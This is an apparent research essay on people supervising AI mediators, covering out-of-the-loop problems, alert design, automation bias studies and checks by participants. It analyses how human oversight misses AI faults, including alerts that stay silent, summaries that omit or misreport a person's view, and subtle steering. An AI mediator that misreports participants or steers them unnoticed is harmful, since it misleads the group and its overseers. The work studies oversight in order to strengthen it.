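A supervisor who notices a fault can't respond to it well without knowing what is going on in the group. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask that person to check the machine and take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, so the person needs more skill than before, but their skills fade because they only watch and get no practice.

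Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need time to understand the current state of a plant. Those who ran processes by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a simulated expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had done the work themselves. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss was smaller when people had kept part of the decision.

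Later evidence mostly supports this, with exceptions. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at handling failures. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported no such trade-off in realistic studies of nuclear plant control. Professional operators in familiar surroundings may stay more aware of the situation than laboratory volunteers, so training probably matters a great deal.

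A supervisor of an AI mediator could easily be in the position of Endsley and Kiris's participants. The supervisor might have read every post in a discussion and know that Anna wants a later deadline, but not realize that she has already given up two other demands to get it. If the supervisor took over and proposed splitting the difference on the deadline, Anna would understandably feel cheated.

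Private messages make this harder. If the AI has been passing on a junior member's objections anonymously, the supervisor has to know which objections are anonymous and not to ask the group who raised them.

A supervisor who steps in partway through a discussion needs time to read what was said. Alsobay and colleagues' LLM wrote about seven messages per discussion, roughly 550 words in total. Near the end of a ten-minute discussion, a supervisor would need more than two minutes to read the LLM's messages alone. A running list of each participant's position, open questions and private commitments would be quicker to read. But if the AI writes the list, the list may repeat the mistake that led the supervisor to step in.

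Giving supervisors some of the mediation to do would probably also help. They could choose between two messages at important moments, or regularly mediate a few groups without the AI. This would keep them in practice and, if the result from navigation also applies to mediation, help them take over faster. However, they could watch fewer groups.

### Whether a takeover helps

Taking over from the AI is worthwhile only if the group does better with a person from then on. The available experiments compare groups that had a human or an AI mediator from the start, so they leave out the difficulty a person would have catching up after taking over halfway through. Their human mediators were also novices, and a professional could do much better.

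*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* covers 164 disputes over a basketball jersey bought online. In each, a human seller argued with an AI playing the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator and some had none. The human mediators were crowd workers who had read short instructions and could earn a bonus for good agreements.

An LLM scored the negative emotion in the seller's messages from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, while the human mediators' messages made no significant difference. The scores are imperfect, since people's ratings of a sample of the same messages had a correlation of 0.58 with the LLM's for anger but almost none for fear and sadness.

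Calmer sellers did not clearly lead to more agreements. Someone walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With so few disputes, these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the AI and human rates runs from about 8 percentage points in the humans' favour to 30 in the AI's.

The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides update their reviews, while a human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise. Sellers got better deals with the AI than with a human mediator when the two sides had different priorities, which is when trade-offs are most useful.

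Alsobay and colleagues found a similar contrast in group decisions. Their human facilitators were ordinary participants with the same basic instructions as the LLM. They sent slightly more messages than the LLM (nine versus seven), but their messages averaged only nine words. A quarter of their messages addressed a particular member of the group, compared with 68% of the LLM's.

Groups with the LLM brought up about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the LLM's groups and 47% of the human facilitators' groups. But groups chose the best city 23% of the time with the LLM, 30% with a human and 31% with no facilitator, and these differences were not statistically significant. A novice who took over from this LLM would probably have drawn less information out of the group, with no clear effect on the group's choice.

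Novices may not help at all. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues gave 98 pairs of disputants a novice human mediator who could speak or stay silent. The pairs reached agreement in 81% of disputes where the mediator spoke and 77% where the mediator stayed silent, a difference that was not significant. Disputants were also no more satisfied when the mediator spoke. Mediators may have spoken mainly in the harder disputes, which would hide a real benefit. They also rated their own performance more highly than the disputants did, so a supervisor's view of a takeover is not good evidence that it worked.

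In the same study, 11% of disputes ended without agreement among the half of novice mediators whose timing was closest to an LLM's, compared with 29% among the other half. This doesn't show that copying the LLM would help. In an easy dispute, the novice and the LLM may both stay silent, so their timing matches, and the dispute ends in agreement anyway.

People who compare single messages also tend to prefer the LLM's. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, 71 of 106 judges chose an LLM's intervention over a novice's. In *Robots in the Middle*, evaluators rated LLM messages better than human ones in 60% of 50 invented disputes, and equal or better in 84%. None of the people who wrote or judged those messages had any mediation experience.

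These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, all of which are now old, so a current AI mediator may well have a larger advantage over novices. They can't show how it would compare with a professional.

A supervisor without mediation training will probably do best to correct a single bad message and let the AI continue. Taking over makes more sense when the AI keeps making the same mistake or the group no longer trusts it. Even then, pausing the discussion and bringing in a professional mediator may be better.

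### Correcting a mistake and apologising

A group can still think less of a mediator after its mistake has been corrected. Do, Kong and colleagues tested this in *To Err is AI* (2023), using a simple chatbot built before today's LLMs were widely available. In the study, 175 people worked in small groups to write an advertisement for a bake sale. Every eight minutes, the chatbot sent each person a private message about how much the members were contributing.

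The researchers deliberately made the chatbot misjudge how much group members were contributing. In some groups, it told every member that they were contributing too little. In others, it told everyone they were contributing enough, although one member was a program that wrote only two short messages. In half the groups of each kind, members could dispute the chatbot's assessment, and it would then apologise and correct itself.

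Members who received false criticism rated their acceptance of the chatbot at 2.69 out of 7 without an apology and 2.81 with one, a very small difference. The apology seemed to help people feel better about the discussion itself. They rated it 6.16 without an apology and 6.39 with one, which was no longer significantly below the rating from the groups with the missed problem. Some people were relieved to hear that the criticism was a mistake, but others thought the chatbot should never have made it.

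Missing a problem did not make the chatbot less popular. Members whose chatbot failed to notice the silent member rated it 4.96, while those whose chatbot sent only general advice rated it 4.01. When the chatbot admitted the oversight, its rating fell to 4.33, although this drop was not quite statistically significant. One person said they had assumed that everyone was contributing because the chatbot had said so twice.

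Participants can therefore be pleased with a mediator that misses problems, and they may see no reason to call for help. In this experiment, the chatbot itself apologised after a participant objected. An apology from a human supervisor might work better, particularly if the supervisor explained what had gone wrong. But it seems safer to prevent a false accusation than to rely on an apology, especially when the participants will have to work together afterwards.

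### Short watches and fewer groups

The best-supported remedy for fading attention is a break. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in his clock test. Telling people how they were doing also worked, but urging them to pay close attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

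A watch of 20 to 30 minutes, followed by a different task, would fit this evidence. But a supervisor who takes over mid-discussion has to catch up, so it would be better to change supervisors between discussions. For longer meetings, the two supervisors could overlap for several minutes. A short pause every few minutes is easy to arrange if someone else can cover the groups or the AI can wait.

Giving each supervisor fewer groups clearly leaves more time to read what participants write and to intervene. There is less evidence that it keeps attention from fading, and someone watching a single quiet group may still drift off. Having fewer groups per supervisor also costs more. At four groups each, 100 simultaneous groups would need 25 supervisors, plus others to cover their breaks.

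In recent search experiments, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers planted known ones and gave immediate feedback, but the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target planted. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. Supervisors could therefore practise on recorded discussions that contain the worst faults, including breaches of confidence, before watching live ones. The organisers should also check the supervisors' false alarm rate, since this practice may make supervisors more suspicious.

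### A pause before high-stakes messages

Another option is to let most messages through and hold the few that could do serious harm until a person approves them. These might include a proposed settlement, anything based on a private message, or an announcement of what the group has agreed.

Suppose a supervisor has ten groups, the AI posts once a minute in each, and the software holds 5% of posts for approval. One held post then arrives every two minutes on average. If each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them takes a quarter of the supervisor's time. Checking every post would take five supervisors working without a break.

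A half-minute delay would often be too long in a chat as fast as the hiring experiment's. In the disputes over the basketball jersey, however, people took strict turns and the mediator could speak after each message, so a pause would have slowed the conversation without making the mediator's message out of date.

It could also be useful to delay ordinary posts by a few seconds and give the supervisor a button to recall them before they appear. Fleck and Mitroff's participants often realised their mistake just after answering, and a supervisor might do the same. Those participants were searching for tools in photographs, so this is only an analogy, but the feature would be easy to test.

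High-stakes messages can be held only if they are recognised first. A rule can reliably catch every final proposal, because the software can detect when it is making one. It is much harder to write a rule to catch remarks that would let colleagues guess who made a private complaint.

### Alerts, and what happens when they stay silent

Alerts let a supervisor cover many groups by flagging only those that seem to need help. LLMs can detect at least some kinds of trouble. Hale and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 disputes message by message and score the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. The scores averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement, compared with 3.2 in those that ended with one. They also rose over time in the disputes that ended without agreement.

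That gap is large enough to be useful, but an alert based on it would still raise many false alarms. The scores within each set of disputes had a standard deviation of about 1.65, so the two averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, an alert set to catch 80% of failing disputes would also sound in about 28% of successful ones. Roughly one in five disputes in this collection failed, so out of 100 disputes, the alert would sound about 38 times, and about 22 of those would be false alarms. A live alert would probably do worse, because these averages include the final messages, when the outcome may already have been obvious.

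People can get angry even when the AI is mediating well, and a group can calmly accept a summary that misreports one of its members. A supervisor therefore needs alerts for the AI's own faults, separate from those for conflict. These faults include a total that doesn't match the participants' proposals or a summary that leaves someone out. A second model could check for them, but it may miss the same ones if it is similar to the mediator.

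The greatest danger is an alert that fails to sound, because the supervisor will have stopped reading the groups without alerts. Suppose a supervisor working without alerts catches half of all faults. With an alert that sounds for 80% of faults, they catch 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The share of all faults they catch still rises from 50% to 74%.

But if the alert never sounds for breaches of confidence, the supervisor's hit rate for those breaches falls from 50% to 10%, which the better overall figure does not show. Under the same assumptions, a supervisor whose alert sounded for fewer than half of all faults would catch fewer faults overall than one with no alert.

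Bainbridge saw this problem with alarms in industrial plants and asked who would notice when the alarm system itself had failed. Asking the operator to keep a log doesn't help much because, as she observed, people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, a supervisor who has to tick a box every ten minutes to confirm that all is well could tick it without paying attention to the discussion.

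A better check is for supervisors to regularly read the discussion in a quiet group chosen at random and record any fault the alert missed. The organisers can also plant faults in recorded discussions to find out which kinds set off the alert. Neither check would quickly reveal that the alert had stopped working during an event, so the software could also send a test alert every few minutes. If one failed to arrive, the supervisor would know something was wrong.

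## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence. For example, a supervisor shows this bias by no longer reading a group's discussion because no alert has sounded. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

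Suppose five neighbours are discussing whether to close their street to cars, and one of them, Maria, objects that ambulances often have to reach her father. Software checks the group statement for missing objections before a supervisor approves it. The supervisor makes an omission error if the statement leaves out Maria's objection, the software raises no alert, and the supervisor doesn't look any further. The supervisor makes a commission error if the statement says all five neighbours support the closure and the supervisor approves it even though Maria's objection is on the same screen.

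A tired supervisor might miss Maria's objection even without software, through ordinary inattention. To tell automation bias from inattention, researchers have to compare people who have the software with people who do the same task without it.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgement, whoever supplied it. A supervisor who thinks 50% of the neighbours' arguments favour the closure might raise that to 60% after reading an AI's estimate of 80%, without accepting the AI's answer.

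*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) treats anchoring and automation bias separately. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers counted automation bias only when wrong advice moved an expert's estimate from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Good advice corrected an expert's mistake in 29. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

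### The flight simulator experiment

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

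Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%), so ordinary inattention can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

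Students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with the aid and 84 without it. With the aid, they got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the twelve that the aid got wrong. If a mistake on one of those twelve had done twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. The same could be true of an AI mediator whose faults are rare but serious.

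Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students, who were earning course credit and had little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which almost every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots agreed that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A supervisor may therefore sincerely but wrongly remember checking the participants' opinions.

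### Attention, trust and expertise

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts two accounts of the bias, one in which people trust the machine too much and another in which they follow it as a mental shortcut. The flight simulator results fit the second account better. The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% when it was actually 94%.

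In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means checking a machine too little, and argue that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the machine for their attention. They may miss evidence that contradicts the machine, either because they never look at it or because they look without taking it in. If this is right, a supervisor with more groups to watch will be more biased, and telling them to trust the AI less may not help much.

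Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Expertise seems to protect somewhat against automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. The researchers deliberately gave them a wrong AI suggestion for 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The very experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy, but they still rated more than half of the cases incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

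Some of this bias may have little to do with machines. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was presented as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people's answers worse whichever source it was attributed to. This fits the result from the consultation tool CAT, where researchers agreed more with each other when one had seen the labels the other had assigned.

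### Biased advice on hiring and lending

In an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if their chosen applicant had done well. Of the professionals, 460 chose alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and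 warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

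Even this weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Those without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

The professionals had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these biases also influenced their choices, about as much with either AI as without one. Adding a human overseer therefore brought some discrimination back into decisions made with the fair AI and did not remove the discrimination already present in the generic AI.

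In a second experiment, people agreed much more closely with a biased AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, people had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose three of the other four, which meant favouring one group.

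For high-status jobs, people without AI advice favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. When they received advice that favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, a bias measured from real models, they did so 75% of the time. They favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. People resisted the most extreme bias a little, especially for low-status jobs, where they followed it in about 85% of decisions.

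A low opinion of the AI did little to stop people from following its recommendations. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, the share favouring white candidates for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Previous hiring experience made no significant difference, although this analysis was exploratory.

These people may not have been making commission errors, because nothing in the CVs contradicted the AI. With four equally good candidates and little time, letting the AI break the tie is reasonable in any single case. The bias shows up only in the overall pattern, so this experiment closely parallels steering by an AI mediator. The candidates' equal quality may also explain part of the contrast with the Commission's study, where the applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals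 had other grounds for choosing.

### Faulty advice from language models

Medical trials show how professionals respond when they have evidence against an AI's answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

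Physicians who received faulty AI advice on three of six cases scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other physicians. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well for both groups, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians used it.

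The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. A physician who misdiagnosed a case after a faulty recommendation, but would also have misdiagnosed it alone, has not necessarily shown automation bias.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because its 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone before seeing the AI's answer. The AI looked up and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

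Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 64% of the time, so they rejected a good deal of correct advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

In those 48 cases, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing citations. Physicians already inclined to believe the AI may have read its citations more generously. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a group statement won't mislead a supervisor just because it quotes the participants.

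### When people correct the machine

The best evidence that people can resist a machine's errors comes from a real workplace, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave hotline workers software that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. The workers decided which calls to investigate. A glitch then caused the software to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the scores it should have shown.

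The software labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which workers could close only with a manager's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with this label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These decisions were mostly good, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

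The workers therefore avoided many omission errors. Their commission errors are harder to count. They investigated about 45% of calls overall and 57% of the cases that the software had wrongly labelled as mandatory, but some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, so they can only suggest what helped. The workers heard the call themselves and had the access and time to look up the county's records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, and they could disagree with it, though in some cases they needed approval. The researchers wonder whether workers who started after the software arrived would do as well.

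People sometimes disagree with a machine too much. De-Arteaga and colleagues review experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when the evidence clearly showed it was more accurate than they were. Researchers have mostly found this in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or students' grades, whereas they have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the right answer.

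People supervising an AI mediator have to check facts, such as whether a group statement includes Maria's objection, and assess forecasts, such as whether the statement will help the neighbours agree. If the same pattern holds here, supervisors will be too quick to accept the AI's account of what people said and to overrule its judgement about what would help them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

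### What a supervisor of an AI mediator has to go on

A supervisor of an AI mediator can have some of the hotline workers' advantages. A supervisor who reads the participants' own words, rather than only the AI's summary, has evidence that does not depend on the AI, just as the workers had the call. Reading everything is practical with a group of five, but rarely with 1,000 participants or several live discussions at once.

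Supervisors are less likely to have previous experience, since an organisation that adopts an AI mediator to avoid paying human ones may well appoint people who have never mediated. Their discretion also depends on the organisation. If supervisors have to justify every rejection but no approvals, they will have a reason to approve doubtful statements.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer also needs self-control, including the ability to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. Interviews after the Commission's experiment show why intentions matter, because professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A council employee supervising a discussion of the council's own plans might similarly let through a statement that understates the opposition, even without deferring to the AI.

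The experimental evidence applies best to faults that a supervisor can check against a record. If an AI mediator gives the wrong figure for someone's proposal or says that everyone agreed when one person did not, the supervisor is in much the same position as the students with their gauges. It is reasonable to expect both omission and commission errors in such cases, although their rates could be very different.

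Two careful people could disagree about whether a statement is balanced. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can identify the true, unbiased outcome. A supervisor who approves a statement may agree with the statement or may be deferring to the AI. Fluent writing could make deference more likely, since *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. Supervisors may check a group statement less carefully because it reads well, but this is conjecture.

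Researchers could test this without an answer key. Wilson and colleagues had no right answer for any single set of CVs, but measured the AI's influence by varying its advice. Researchers could similarly write two fluent statements from the same five opinions, one leaning slightly towards closing the street and one slightly against, then give each supervisor one at random and ask where the group stands. If supervisors' answers leaned the same way as the statement they had seen, the AI's wording would be influencing their judgement, whichever answer was fairer.

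### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One popular remedy is to have people reach their own view before seeing the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on that advice. This approach also leaves a record of what the person thought, so an organisation can see when the AI changed their mind.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is only a partial remedy. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all done this, and they still gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI misled them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone. Whether the physician or the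 AI goes first may therefore matter less than one would hope.

For a group statement, the blind list of participants' main points should help most with catching omissions, because it includes points the draft might leave out. The organisation could make the list harder to disregard by requiring the supervisor to give a short reason for approving any draft that omits a listed point. Neither measure seems to have been tested in mediation.

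### Explanations

Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

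*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile the results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph in which the AI explains why its statement is fair adds reading without giving the supervisor anything to check. Linking each sentence of the statement to the opinion it is based on makes checking quick and would expose a claim that nobody in the group made.

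Links are much less useful for catching omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. It would be better to also show where each participant's main point appears in the statement. The supervisor would then see a blank beside Maria's name. This helps only if the software matches points to sentences correctly, and a false match could be as persuasive as a misleading citation.

### Warnings

General warnings do little by themselves. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, and the professionals with the generic AI knew that it could lead them to discriminate. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including its weaknesses.

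A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of warning in a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. As in the earlier trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult an AI, this time ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

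Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings are one of the few remedies with a positive result from a randomised trial on modern AI, but the true benefit could be small. The physicians saw both kinds of warning together, so it isn't clear how much the traffic light contributed. The researchers also inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than natural ones.

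An organisation could use the same idea for group statements by having several LLMs compare each draft with the participants' opinions. The models could probably catch a swapped position or an invented claim. But they would approve a draft with a bias they all share, and that approval carries the same danger as an alert that fails to go off.

Training people to notice their own biases has weaker support. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and traits, before they chose candidates. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including such tests in hiring training may reduce bias. Taking the test first appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. But none of the direct comparisons between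 taking the test before and after choosing was statistically significant, so the effect needs further study before it can justify a training programme.

### Training and accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training aimed directly at automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can doubt a wrong instruction but has no cue to start checking when the system gives no alert. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add that several mechanisms can produce omission errors, and that training does not address all of them.

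Letting people experience the machine's failures may work better than describing them. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. This is another reason for supervisors to practise on recorded discussions with known faults and to see afterwards which faults they missed.

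Feedback during ordinary work would serve a similar purpose. The professionals in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Their results on planted faults would provide some of that data.

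Making supervisors personally accountable is easy, but its effects on automation bias are inconsistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced the bias. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply have been more careful people, in which case selecting careful supervisors would work better than threatening supervisors with blame. Blame could also backfire if an organisation notices only the faults that supervisors let through, because the safest course for supervisors would then be to reject anything doubtful.

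## Participants and second reviewers as further checks

Participants know what they meant, which no supervisor does. If a group statement reports that Maria is worried about parking when she is worried about ambulances, a supervisor has to reread her opinion to find the mistake, but Maria will see it at once. A second supervisor doesn't know what she meant either, but may notice something the first one missed.

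### Which faults participants can catch

In the Habermas Machine, each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement. Critiques are probably the best protection against a missing or misreported position, because the person who holds it can explain what is wrong and what the text should say. They are much less useful against a false claim that the whole group believes, or against steering towards an option that everyone finds acceptable.

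Sometimes only one person can catch a fault. Suppose each of five participants notices 40% of the faults they could recognise. If a statement insults the whole group and they each read it independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If the statement leaves out Maria's objection and only she could recognise the omission, the chance that anyone notices is 40%.

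Ranking alternatives takes less effort than writing a critique, and it can stop a draft that misstates someone's view from winning. But a low rank doesn't explain what is wrong, the majority can outvote the one person who knows the draft is wrong, and ranking can't remove a fault that all the drafts share. People also rate such texts inconsistently. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested a forerunner of the Habermas Machine and had participants rate every statement twice. They discarded the ratings of about a third of participants because they were too inconsistent.

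In the same experiments, the researchers sometimes left out one or two of a group's five opinions without telling anyone, and the model wrote the statement from the rest. Those whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same.

That 0.47-point difference is real but too small to identify the person affected. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumption), the difference would be about a third of that, so a single rating would reveal little more than a single allocation did in the charity example. Some of the people left out probably lost nothing, because someone else had made the same point. Asking participants a direct question, for example whether the statement includes their main point, would probably work better than asking them to rate their agreement.

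A button for reporting harm suits faults that can't wait for the next round, such as an insult or a breach of confidence. The junior colleague with a hospital appointment would recognise a phrase that gives her away, even if a supervisor had missed it, but by then her colleagues would have read it too. It would be safer to show her the AI's paraphrase of her private message before the group sees it, as the parties in AI arbitration check the summary of their case before the analysis begins.

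A right to veto the final text lets participants block it for any fault they notice and care about. The main weakness is social pressure. If five neighbours have spent an hour on a compromise and four of them would resent the fifth for blocking it, she may accept a statement that misrepresents her. A private vote reduces that pressure, but a veto still lets one person hold out for better terms. Participants also have no reason to veto a text they like, and they may like and trust a mediator that has steered them.

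### Nine reports, all by mistake

Bakker and colleagues gave participants a button labelled "Report Harmful Content" and told them to press it if they saw anything offensive or inappropriate. Across 746 groups and 3,211 people, participants pressed it nine times, and each time they said it was a mistake.

By the same rule as for error-free audits, this result means that the rate of reported harm is at most about three divided by 746, or 0.4% (one group in 250), at 95% confidence. That is reassuring for a model from 2022, but a service that mediated 100,000 discussions a year could still have up to 400 with reports of harm.

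The limit applies only to conditions like those in the experiment. The researchers read all 3,500 model-generated questions and removed 578, some because they might provoke extremist or discriminatory views and others because they were nonsensical or too technical. An organisation that mediates real disputes can't drop a question because it makes people angry. The participants were also strangers who gave their opinions anonymously, so the AI had little confidential information to reveal.

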